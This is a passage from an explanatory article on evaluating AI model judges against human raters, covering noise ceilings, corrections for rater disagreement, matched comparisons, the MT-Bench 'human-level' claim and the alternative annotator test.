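1. Average the ratings of each item, and calculate the variance of these averages across the items. Call it V.
2. For each item, calculate the sample variance of its ratings and divide it by the number of ratings. The mean of these values over all the items, N, estimates how much of V is noise.
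3. The ceiling is √((V − N) / V).

The five ratings of the chatbot's reply about the missing present (2, 3, 3, 4 and 5) have a sample variance of 1.3, so that item would contribute 1.3 / 5 = 0.26 to the mean in step 2. An item with 50 ratings and the same variance would contribute 0.026.

The square of rho-Perfect should equal the correlation between two similar panels of raters. To check the estimator, Cumlin split the raters in each of four datasets into two groups, calculated the squared value from one group alone, and compared it with the actual correlation between the groups.

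| Dataset | Items | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC, speech quality | 4,974 clips | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens, film ratings | 1,349 films | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS, speech quality | 20,100 clips | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP, emotional intensity of music | 60 songs | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The predictions are good on three datasets and slightly low on SOMOS. When Cumlin divided each item's ratings instead of the raters, the predicted and actual correlations on SOMOS matched at 0.281. An intraclass correlation that assumes panels of equal size did much worse on MovieLens, where films had between 5 and 583 ratings. It gave a reliability of 0.898, but the two groups correlated at only 0.728. Another common method, which compares a random half of the raters with the full panel, gave 0.716 on SOMOS, more than double the actual correlation. Cumlin attributes this to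 half of the ratings being on both sides of the comparison.

A simpler remedy is to discard the extra ratings. In *SCRIBE*, items had from 8 to 20 ratings each, so the researchers repeatedly drew eight per item and averaged the results over the draws. The resulting ceiling applies to an average of eight raters, so scoring the model against all the available ratings would require a different ceiling.

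### Low scores on difficult subsets

Cumlin's speech example shows why a ceiling is useful. DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how good a recording sounds, correlated at 0.873 with the average of five raters on 2,500 clips from the NISQA dataset. Its results were much worse for some kinds of clip.

| Clips | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered (some frequencies removed) | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
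| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

On the clips with bursts of distortion, the ceiling was only 0.70, so some of the fall from 0.873 to 0.392 comes from the ratings. But the model still scored far below the 0.70 expected of a perfect predictor. Closing most of that gap would require improving the model, though better ratings would make the diagnosis more precise.

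A ceiling can be lower because the items vary less, even if people disagree no more about them. Clean clips probably all sound fairly good, which leaves less variation to predict. If the shared variance in the example population fell from 1 to 0.25 and the noise stayed at 2, the ceiling for a panel of five would fall from 0.85 to 0.62. A ceiling for a whole dataset therefore does not apply to a subset of it.

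### Leave-one-out and intraclass ceilings

Papers use "ceiling" both for the score a perfect predictor could reach and for the score a typical person reaches. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both. They asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a given attribute, such as "a chiseled jawline". Each of the 316 attributes received about 17 ratings per gender.

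Wan and colleagues calculated the leave-one-rater-out ceiling by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then averaging the results over all the raters. The intraclass ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the average rating, √ρₖ. In the example population, with six raters, the leave-one-rater-out ceiling would be 0.49 and the intraclass ceiling would be 0.87. Wan and colleagues call both figures ceilings, but they correctly describe the first as human-level performance and the second as the limit for an ideal model.

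Wan and colleagues note that a model may occasionally exceed either figure because of sampling noise. Unless the evaluation is flawed, chance is the main reason a model would exceed the intraclass ceiling. But a good model should exceed the leave-one-out figure, because it can learn what many people have in common, whereas one person's ratings contain all of that person's noise. Many of the 16 language models in the study came close to or exceeded the leave-one-out figure for women and non-binary people, so they matched the average about as well as a typical participant did.

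After allowing for how reliable people's own ratings were, Wan and colleagues concluded that the models as a group were better aligned with human ratings for women and non-binary people than for men. Before that adjustment, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. It seemed to do worst for non-binary people, but people's own ratings were also least reliable for that group.

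The group average must exclude the rater being compared with it. In the example population, a rater correlates at 0.47 with the average of four others but at 0.68 with the average of all five, because that average includes the rater's own noise. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), which compares image models with people's brain activity, notes that even pure noise would produce a correlation of 1/√n between a participant and a group of n that includes them, or 0.45 for a group of five.

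### Correcting for noise in labels

With labels there is no average score to split into shared and individual parts. A common substitute is the symmetric-noise model, which assumes that every item has one true label. Each rater gives that label with probability r and otherwise picks one of the remaining K − 1 labels at random. Two raters then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

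agreement between raters = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

A researcher who knows how often raters agree can solve this for r. If the model gives the true label with probability m, its expected agreement with one rater is

agreement with the model = mr + (1 − m)(1 − r) / (K − 1)

and a researcher who knows r can solve this for m.

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, apply these formulas to travel plans. They recruited 203 travel experts and had three judge each of 1,468 pairs of itineraries. The experts could choose either plan or say that neither was satisfactory, so K is 3. Two experts agreed 71.7% of the time, which gives r = 0.839. TripScore, which combines fixed rules with ratings from a language model, agreed with the experts' labels 60.3% of the time. The correction raises that to 68.9%, which Qu and colleagues report as 82.1% of the human ceiling (0.689 / 0.839).

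That figure is probably too high. The formula for m describes agreement with a single expert, but Qu and colleagues scored TripScore against the majority vote of three. Under their own assumptions, when a majority exists, it is right about 96% of the time, more often than a single expert. Using 0.96 in place of 0.839 gives a corrected score of about 62%, close to the raw 60.3%. They also left out the pairs on which the experts reached no clear winner. On the remaining pairs, guessing at random would be right half the time, so even the corrected score is not far above chance.

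To check their model, Qu and colleagues used r to predict that all three experts would agree 59.4% of the time. The actual figure was 59.0%. This close match supports the arithmetic, but it cannot show that each pair had a true answer. The formulas would give the same predictions if, for every pair, 84% of experts sincerely preferred one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, even though nobody would have made a mistake. In that case, r measures the size of the majority, and m measures how often TripScore agrees with it. Calling m accuracy is reasonable when raters are looking up a fact, but much harder to defend when they are choosing between two holidays.

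### When the assumptions fail

The ceiling for averaged scores requires raters' deviations to be independent, although it does not require a true answer. Suppose the five raters in the example population discussed the items beforehand, so that of their noise variance of 2, 0.5 is shared by the whole panel and 1.5 is individual. Any two raters' scores would correlate at 0.5, and the Spearman-Brown formula would put the panel's reliability at 0.83 and the ceiling at 0.91. A model that perfectly predicted the wider population's average would reach only 0.75, and a researcher would wrongly blame the model for the gap.

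Splitting the panel cannot reveal this problem because both halves contain the common error. Cumlin tries to check independence directly and reports that the covariance between the two halves' errors is less than 10⁻¹⁸ in all four datasets. Real ratings would produce some covariance by chance, so a value that close to zero probably results from how Cumlin calculated it, and is weak evidence that the errors were independent.

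Differences in leniency cause a smaller problem. If the same people rate every item, a harsh rater lowers every average by the same amount and the correlation does not change. If different people rate different items, an item may score badly because it got harsh raters, so differences in leniency add noise. The simplest intraclass correlation always counts these differences as noise, so it sets the ceiling too low when everyone rated every item.

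The model and the panel also need to judge the same thing. A ceiling from one panel applies only to people like those raters. In Parkinson and colleagues' study, the raters were volunteers recruited through the project's website. Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that even two reliable panels can measure different things.

The derivation further assumes that the model sees only the item. If half of the noise in the example population were stable personal taste, a model that knew each rater's taste could reach 0.82 against a single rater, instead of 0.58. A model can also exceed the ceiling on ratings that it trained on, because, as Pieper and Voran point out, it can learn the noise in them. (Predicting the whole spread of people's answers, instead of their average, calls for different ceilings.)

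### How many items and ratings are enough

The ceiling is an expected value, so a perfect predictor will score above it on some samples and below it on others. In the example population, the ceiling is 0.85. If the scores there follow a normal distribution, a perfect predictor tested on 20 items would get a correlation between about 0.64 and 0.94 in 95% of samples. With 500 items, the range narrows to between 0.82 and 0.87. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items and at least three ratings per item.

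The estimate of the ceiling is also uncertain, and dividing by it can give absurd results when it is close to zero. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) shows this with two measures of how difficult images are for a neural network to learn. Both measures vary when the network is retrained from a different random starting point, so the training runs play the part of raters. Within each of 100 image classes, Li and Ni divided the correlation between the two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is Spearman's 1904 correction for noise in both measures. The result was larger than 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, which is impossible for a real correlation, and in one class it was about 24,000. Each class had about 500 images but only two training runs, and some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative.

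Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error remains infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate data, because the estimated reliability can still fall arbitrarily close to zero. They recommend reporting a corrected value only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. In simulations with 500 items, this method reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

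### Dividing a score by its ceiling

When the assumptions hold, dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling estimates how well it would correlate with the average scores of an unlimited panel of raters. For DNSMOS Pro on clips with bursts of distortion, the result is 0.392 / 0.701, or 0.56. This means that the model accounts for about 31% of the variance in the panel's average scores (0.56² = 0.31), not that it gets 56% of judgements right.

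Dividing a model's score by its ceiling is most useful for comparing results from panels of different sizes. In the example population, a model that scores 0.50 against single raters and one that scores 0.73 against panels of five are about equally good, because both reach roughly 86% of their ceilings. Within one dataset, the division doesn't change the models' ranking, because every score is divided by the same ceiling.

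Comparing a low score with the ceiling can also rule out rater noise as the cause. In the study of local model judges, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the average of nine raters had a reliability of 0.996, which puts the ceiling at 0.998. Dividing the judges' correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 by that ceiling barely changes them. Parkinson and colleagues' model is a less extreme case, with a corrected correlation of about 0.36. They also tested a second model, which had done 44% better on a separate benchmark but reached only 0.250 on the street photographs. The two models' predictions correlated at just 0.155, and the researchers suggest that some constraint outside the models limited both. Disagreement among the raters cannot be that constraint, because both models reached only about a third of the ceiling.

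A ratio close to 1 means that the model has captured nearly everything about the raters' shared judgement that can be learned from the panel's average. The model may still perform worse for some groups of raters or kinds of item than for others. Testing whether it matches people better than a person would requires the leave-one-out comparison.

Large corrections also depend heavily on their assumptions, so collecting more ratings is often better than dividing by a low ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for their photographs would be about 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. They recommend publishing the number and spread of ratings per item alongside the ceiling, and they report both the corrected and uncorrected scores for their own model.

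## Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Researchers have long assumed that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with one another. The assumption sounds like common sense, but simple arithmetic refutes it. Suppose that on every item in a yes/no task, 70% of people would give one answer and 30% the other. Two random people agree if both give the commoner answer or both give the rarer one:

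0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

If 70% of people give the more common of two answers, a model that always gives that answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Two people agree less often, because they disagree whenever only one of them gives the less common answer, and that could be either person. The model never gives it, so it disagrees with a person only when that person does.

If a share p of people gives the more common answer, a model that always gives that answer exceeds human-human agreement by p − (p² + (1 − p)²), which simplifies to (2p − 1)(1 − p). This lead is zero when everybody agrees or when people split evenly, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split 75/25. The model can still lead if it sometimes picks the less common answer. In the 70/30 example, it only has to pick the more common answer on more than 70% of items, which is how often a typical person picks it.

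Both the model and a person agree more with a panel's majority than with a single rater, because the majority gives the more common answer more often than a single rater does.

| Compared with | Model | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 70% | 58% |
| The majority of a panel of five | 84% | 63% |

A researcher who compared the 63% with the 58% would conclude that an ordinary person agrees with people better than people do.

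### Where the upper bound came from

*Inter-annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers, some by prominent researchers, that say agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance. None of the six cites any evidence for this, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature-search service could find a source for it.

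Six papers described 20 systems that scored higher than the level of agreement among human annotators. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, identifying heart attacks from health records, and spotting misplaced stress in German spoken by French speakers. The systems' median score was 0.836, and median human agreement was 0.75.

Some of these comparisons are inexact. Most of the systems' scores were F1, which combines the share of correct items that a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct. F1 equals kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero. One system detected lies in recordings of real trials, where the annotators' kappas were between 0.01 and 0.20. Whether someone lied has a correct answer, so a system can detect lies without agreeing with the annotators. Boguslav and Cohen searched for counterexamples, so their count does not show how common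 such systems are, though one valid counterexample is enough to disprove the bound.

James describes the upper bound as a long-held assumption that recent model-based evaluation has challenged. The 70/30 example shows that the assumption was wrong regardless of recent progress in AI.

### When a model falls below the raters

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the upper bound with simulated raters and a very simple model. Each simulation had three steps:

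1. Each item was a single number, x, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rater labelled it "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so raters split evenly when x was 0, while about 95% would say "yes" when x was 3.
2. Two raters labelled the same 100 test items. Each also labelled a different half of 1,000 training items.
3. A logistic regression learned from the training labels and then labelled the test items.

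Over 100 simulations, the model's average kappa with the raters was about 0.35, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.16. The 70/30 example gives similar values, 0.40 and 0.16, if the more common answer is "yes" on half of the items.

The two raters followed the same formula, so they could just as well be one person labelling the items twice. A model can therefore agree with a person more often than that person agrees with their own earlier answers.

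Richie and colleagues then made the simulations more realistic. They gave the raters different thresholds for saying "yes", made them more consistent, let them use information that the model lacked, and added randomness to the model's answers. They ran 54 combinations of these settings 400 times each, and in eight of them the model agreed with the raters less than the raters agreed with each other.

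In all eight cases, the raters used information hidden from the model. In seven of them, the model's answers were also partly random. In the eighth, the raters shared the same threshold, applied it very consistently and relied heavily on the hidden information. Differences between the raters' thresholds increased the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each of the two raters than they were to each other.

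A model judge has a harder task than the simulated model, which learned from the same two raters it was tested on. A judge usually applies standards from its own training and may lack context that the raters have, so it won't necessarily agree with them more than they agree with each other.

### What is left of the claim

Low agreement among people still predicts low agreement with a model. If opinion on every item shifted from 90/10 to 60/40, human-human agreement would fall from 82% to 52%, and the best possible model's agreement with a random person would fall from 90% to 60%. Across the first set of simulations by Richie and colleagues, human-human agreement and the model's agreement had a correlation of 0.48.

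Boguslav and Cohen found a similar correlation, 0.51, between human agreement and system scores across all the systems they examined. It was 0.81 among the 20 systems that beat human agreement, partly because of how that group was selected. A system that beats a human agreement of 0.9 has to score between 0.9 and 1, so high human agreement always comes with a high score in this group.

The same pattern appears with language models. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. A model judge matched the most common label more closely when more of the five had chosen it. But high agreement among people does not ensure high agreement with the model. Even on the unanimous turns, the judge scored only 0.63 on the full rating scale, compared with 0.93 on a two-label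 version.

Treating the prediction as a limit can waste good data. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a 2015 set of word pairs with human similarity ratings. Its creators collected new ratings partly because models had already reached the level of human-human agreement on older sets. Richie and colleagues argue that the older sets could still have helped researchers improve their models.

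### Mismatched comparisons

In a mismatched comparison, researchers score a model against the average or majority judgement of several people, then compare that score with the agreement between individuals. The model is therefore measured against a less noisy reference than the individuals are.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured how much meaning survives when a model translates an English sentence into another language and back. Three small language models from different companies scored the results from 1 to 5, and three professional linguists scored 300 of them as a check. The three models' average score correlated at 0.78 with the linguists' average. Burkert and colleagues call this at least as high as the agreement among the linguists, whose individual scores correlated at 0.71. But averages correlate more strongly than individual scores because averaging cancels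 some of the scorers' differences. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the averages of two such panels of linguists would correlate at about 0.88.

The table fills in the other comparisons. The study gives the values 0.65, 0.71 and 0.78, and the rest are estimates from its correlations.

| Scores from | Correlation with one linguist | Correlation with the average of three linguists |
|---|---|---|
| One model judge | 0.65 | about 0.72 |
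| Three model judges, averaged | about 0.69 | 0.78 |
| One other linguist | 0.71 | about 0.79 |
| Three other linguists, averaged | about 0.79 | about 0.88 |

In both columns, three judges together do about as well as one linguist. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the judges already correlate at 0.83 with one another. Even the average of an unlimited number would correlate at only about 0.79 with the three linguists. The judges seem to share a standard that differs somewhat from the linguists'.

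All these correlations may also be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Most translations score near the top of the scale, but Burkert and colleagues sampled equal numbers of translations from four bands of judge scores. They call this a more stringent test, but it widens the spread of quality, which usually raises a correlation. The judges may still be good enough to rank translation models, which is what the benchmark uses them for.

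*SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a more extreme example. At least three people rated each of 1,200 figures from computer-science papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The best automated judge, built on GPT-5.6-Sol, came within one point of the raters' average on 93.4% of the figures, while two raters came within one point of each other on only 71.5%. But a program that gave every figure the average score of 8.13 would come within one point of the raters' average on 87.9%, because most published figures are good. That program cannot tell a good figure from a bad one, yet its percentage is 16 points higher than the one for two raters. Deng and colleagues warn that the judge's percentage and the raters' percentage measure different things.

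Comparing people with an average too doesn't solve this problem. A typical rater's score was 0.70 points from the average of the other raters, while the constant score was 0.57 points from the full average and the best judge was 0.42. The constant beats a typical rater because individual quirks affect people's scores more than differences between the figures being rated do. Measures of closeness therefore need to be paired with a correlation, since a constant score cannot correlate with anything. The best judge's rank correlation with the raters' average was 0.60. If the raters' alpha of 0.51 roughly equals the reliability of one rater, another person would correlate with the average of three at about 0.62. By that estimate, the judge orders figures about as well as one person does.

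Comparing a model with the majority rating, but people with each other, can exaggerate a real lead. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studied image generators that write a plan before they draw. Four annotators rated how well 168 images matched their descriptions, from 0 to 2. The model judge had a weighted kappa of 0.729 with the annotators' majority, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.531. Against individual annotators, the judge's kappas were between 0.53 and 0.58, which cuts its lead from about 0.20 to less than 0.03.

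Xu and colleagues also report a much fairer comparison. The judge correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four annotators, while each annotator correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three. Using an average of four people instead of three raises the judge's correlation by only about 0.02, so the judge still matched the panel slightly better than any of the annotators did.

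### What "human-level" meant on MT-Bench

The best-known claim of human-level judgement comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then judged which of two answers was better.

| Comparisons | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
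|---|---|---|---|
| First question, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| First question, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a random question. GPT-4's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other are therefore comparable in one important way, since both were measured against individual people.

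The figures of 85% and 81%, however, leave out ties. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie. Leaving out ties therefore removed every comparison on which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts, along with those that people found too close to call. These made up about a third of the comparisons behind each figure. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people was three percentage points higher than people's agreement with each other on the first question, and one point lower on the follow-up.

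"Human-level" meant that GPT-4 agreed with a graduate student about as often as another graduate student did when judging these chatbots' answers to these questions. The chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B, which Meta had not trained for conversation, to GPT-4. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were similarly good, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. A benchmark with more closely matched chatbots would have produced a lower overall agreement rate.

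GPT-4 could reach "human-level" agreement and still judge answers incorrectly. In a separate test with the standard prompt, it accepted a wrong answer to a maths question in 14 of 20 cases. Later models are much better at maths.

### Making a matched comparison

A matched comparison asks whether the model or another person would better match the same reference. It has four steps:

1. Hold out one rater and combine the other raters' answers into a reference.
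2. Score the model and the held-out rater against this reference, using the same items and the same statistic.
3. Repeat this with each rater held out in turn, and average the results.
4. Resample the items many times to get a confidence interval for the difference between the model and the people.

A common shortcut in step 2 is to score the model against the whole panel but each person against only the other raters. In the 70/30 example with five raters, and ties settled by a coin toss, a person matches the majority of the other four 61% of the time. The model matches that same majority 78% of the time, a lead of 17 points over the person. With the shortcut, the model is scored against the majority of all five, which it matches 84% of the time, so its lead grows to 22 points.

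Holding out one rater from a panel of three leaves only two, and their combined answer is not much steadier than one person's. For a panel this small, a pairwise comparison works better, in which the model's average agreement with individual raters is compared with the average agreement between pairs of raters.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to re-examine three earlier studies of model judges in software engineering. The judges had rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, which are short notes explaining a change to a program. The judge that each study had found best scored below the held-out human overall, despite the advantage of being scored against the full panel. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better. A model can in principle beat human-human agreement by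 being less noisy, but these judges probably differed systematically from people in ways that outweighed this advantage.

Small samples make many matched comparisons inconclusive. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, three pairs of annotators each labelled 30 responses. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, a gap equivalent to two responses out of 90.

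In *ValueGround* (2026), a benchmark about cultural values in images, a judge's total scores had a correlation of 0.633 with the average of four reviewers' scores. Each reviewer's correlation with the other three was 0.581 on average. There were only 36 examples, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.80. The judge's lead also didn't hold on one of the four questions, where its correlation was only 0.345 and the reviewers' was 0.520.

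### Contested items

Earlier studies found that model judges seem to beat people on the items people dispute most. Selecting items for disagreement can produce this result by itself. If we keep only the yes/no items on which two raters disagreed, their agreement with each other is zero. A third person must match exactly one of them on each item, so the third person's agreement with the two raters averages 50%. The third person appears far better than the first two, even if all three are equally good.

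He and colleagues used two controls for this effect. For the commit messages, which had six raters, they used three raters to determine which messages were contested and the other three for the comparison, and repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first three. For the other control, they held out one rater, used the rest to select the contested items, and then scored the held-out rater in the model's place. On contested code summaries, people in this role showed the same apparent advantage that GPT-4-turbo had shown in judging content, so the advantage was not evidence that GPT-4-turbo judged those summaries better than a person would.

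### What better-than-human judgement would require

A model that wins a matched comparison predicts the panel's answers better than one person does. It may do this by giving the most common answer every time. In *Judge's Verdict*, the human experts' kappas with one another averaged 0.801, and a few models scored slightly higher, including Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813. Han and colleagues suggest that these models may be filtering out human inconsistency, or may be missing the nuances behind legitimate disagreement. Both can be true, because the model in the 70/30 example ignores the other 30% of people whether they were careless or had good reasons.

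Beating one person is also an easy test to pass. A more informative measure is the number of people whose average would match the panel as well as the model does. For the three judges in *M-GATE*, that number is about one. Uehara's system for scoring spoken English did about as well as an average of four raters would. Matching four raters is much stronger evidence than beating one, and the measure also shows how many raters someone would have to hire to do equally well.

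To show that a model's judgement is better, rather than just closer to the panel's, researchers need evidence beyond the panel's original answers. They can use the correct answer if the task has one, or ask people to reconsider if the task is subjective. When people disagreed with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. This suggests that GPT-4's judgement was sometimes better, but people might have been just as willing to change their minds for another person. A fairer test would show them judgements from both people and models, with reasons, without revealing which came from a model.

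The model's errors also must not favour one side of the comparison researchers want to make. Xu and colleagues checked this with 40 new prompts and two annotators. On the scale from 0 to 2, their judge rated images made from a short, correct description 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own plan. The annotators put the difference at 0.03. The same judge had matched the four annotators slightly better than they matched one another. Xu and colleagues concluded that the short description was as good as the generator's plan, not better.

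## Deciding whether a model can take a human rater's place

A researcher with 10,000 comments to label might pay people to label the first hundred and let a model label the rest, provided that the model labels about as well as they do. A matched comparison estimates whether the model or a person is closer to the panel, but it has no pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test with a pass mark, the alt-test, which gives a yes or no answer on whether the model can replace human raters.

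### The alternative annotator test

The test needs at least three raters, and Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. It has six steps:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, measure how closely the model's answer and the left-out rater's answer match the answers of the remaining raters. For labels, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. For scores, it is the root mean squared distance from their scores.
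3. Calculate M, the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the rater, and H, the share on which the rater is at least as close as the model. A tie counts towards both.
4. Test whether the rater's lead, H − M, is smaller than an allowance called epsilon (ε). If it clearly is, the model "wins" against that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
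6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters the model won against. The model passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

The chatbot's reply about the missing birthday present illustrates steps 1 to 3. Five people scored it 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the model gave it a 3. If we leave out the person who gave it a 5, the model's score is 0.7 points from the other four scores and the person's is 2.1 points from them, so the model is closer. If we leave out one of the people who gave it a 3, the model and that person tie. On this item, the model is at least as close to the other four scores as each person left out.

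Step 4 is a paired t-test:

t = (H − M − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of items. Each item contributes −1 if the model is closer, 1 if the rater is closer and 0 if they tie, and s is the standard deviation of these values. With 100 items, the model wins at the usual 5% level if t is below about −1.66.

The correction in step 5 is needed because every extra test adds a chance of a lucky win. The tests also overlap, since each rater helps to judge the others. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a different limit. With three raters, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that test, and every test with a smaller p-value, as a win. If the p-values were 0.0002, 0.015 and 0.24, the model would win against two of the three raters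 and pass.

### Two models, one rater

Suppose a researcher sets ε to 0.15 and compares two models with the same rater on 100 items. Model A is at least as close as the rater on 85 items, and the rater is at least as close as model A on 78. The figures for model B are 70 and 80.

| | Model closer | Rater closer | Tied | H − M | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 100 items | 22 | 15 | 63 | −0.07 | −3.6 |
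| Model B, 100 items | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.10 | −0.7 |
| Model B, 1,000 items | 200 | 300 | 500 | 0.10 | −2.3 |

Model A wins easily. It was closer to the rest of the panel more often than the rater was, and the allowance adds to its lead. Model B does not win on 100 items, but it does on 1,000 items at the same rates. If those rates held against all three raters on a panel, model B would have a winning rate of 100% even after the correction, although each rater would be closer to the rest of the panel more often than model B was.

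The arithmetic is sound, because the test only checks whether the model is worse by less than ε. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Model B trails by 10 percentage points, the allowance is 15, and 1,000 items are enough to be fairly sure that the true gap is below 15. "Wins" is a poor word for this result, because a model can pass the test while doing worse than the human rater.

### What epsilon decides

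With unlimited items, ε alone would decide which models pass. Model B would always pass at 0.15 and always fail at 0.05. With fewer items the result is less reliable, and with 100 a good model can easily fail, so a failed test is weak evidence that a model is worse than people. For example, if a model is exactly as good as the rater and the two tie on half of the items, the model would win against that rater only about two times in three with ε at 0.15, even before the correction for several raters.

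Calderon and colleagues call ε a cost-benefit parameter, because a model saves money and effort that may be worth a small loss of quality. They suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. So a model replacing an expert is allowed to be worse by twice as much as one replacing a crowd worker. They reason that experts cost more and are more reliable, and they advise a smaller ε when raters agree poorly. But people usually hire experts when mistakes have serious consequences, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. They do list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider, and they accept any value a researcher can justify.

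The choice of ε strongly affects the verdict. Across the paper's ten datasets, all the models failed with ε below 0.05, except on one dataset, and nearly all of them passed with ε above 0.3. A researcher who picked ε after seeing the results could get almost any verdict. Fixing ε in advance is safer, as is reporting H − M with a confidence interval so that readers can apply their own ε. For model B on 1,000 items, the interval of about 0.06 to 0.14 is much more informative than a verdict of "passed".

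### The average advantage probability

The winning rate is a crude way to compare models, since with three raters it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Calderon and colleagues define another measure for comparing models, the average advantage probability, which is the average of M over all the raters. It estimates the probability that the model's answer to an item is at least as close to the panel's as a randomly chosen rater's is.

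Ties count in the model's favour, so an M of 0.5 does not mean that the model and the rater are equally good. Model B is worse than the rater even though its M is 0.70. Ties are common when there are only a few labels and rare when people write free text, so M can be used to rank models on one dataset but not to compare results across datasets. For example, GPT-4o scored 0.77 on MT-Bench, where raters choose between chatbot answers, but did not beat any rater. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed with 0.61 on a task where people described shapes in their own words.

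Calderon and colleagues also prove that a judge would score a perfect 1 by always giving the panel's majority answer for labels, or the panel's average for scores. The test therefore rewards matching the panel's consensus. In the 70/30 example with a panel of three, a model that always gave the more common answer would have an average advantage probability of 0.97, and on 100 items it would usually pass even with ε set to 0.

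### Results with models from 2024

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The last two could not process images, so they were not tested on two of the datasets. The table gives the results for prompts that contained no examples.

| Task | Raters | ε | Models that passed | Highest average advantage probability |
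|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings from restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.94 |
| Framing of climate articles | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 0.92 |
| Features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0.81 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 0.80 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 | 0.77 |
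| Relation between two words | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 | 0.74 |
| Descriptions of tangram shapes | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.61 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.77 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 | 0.62 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 cases. They did best at working out what a reviewer thought of a restaurant, which a reader can mostly find in the text, and worst at judging the quality of other models' writing, which is the main job of a model judge. The raters also differed between these tasks, which may explain part of the difference in results.

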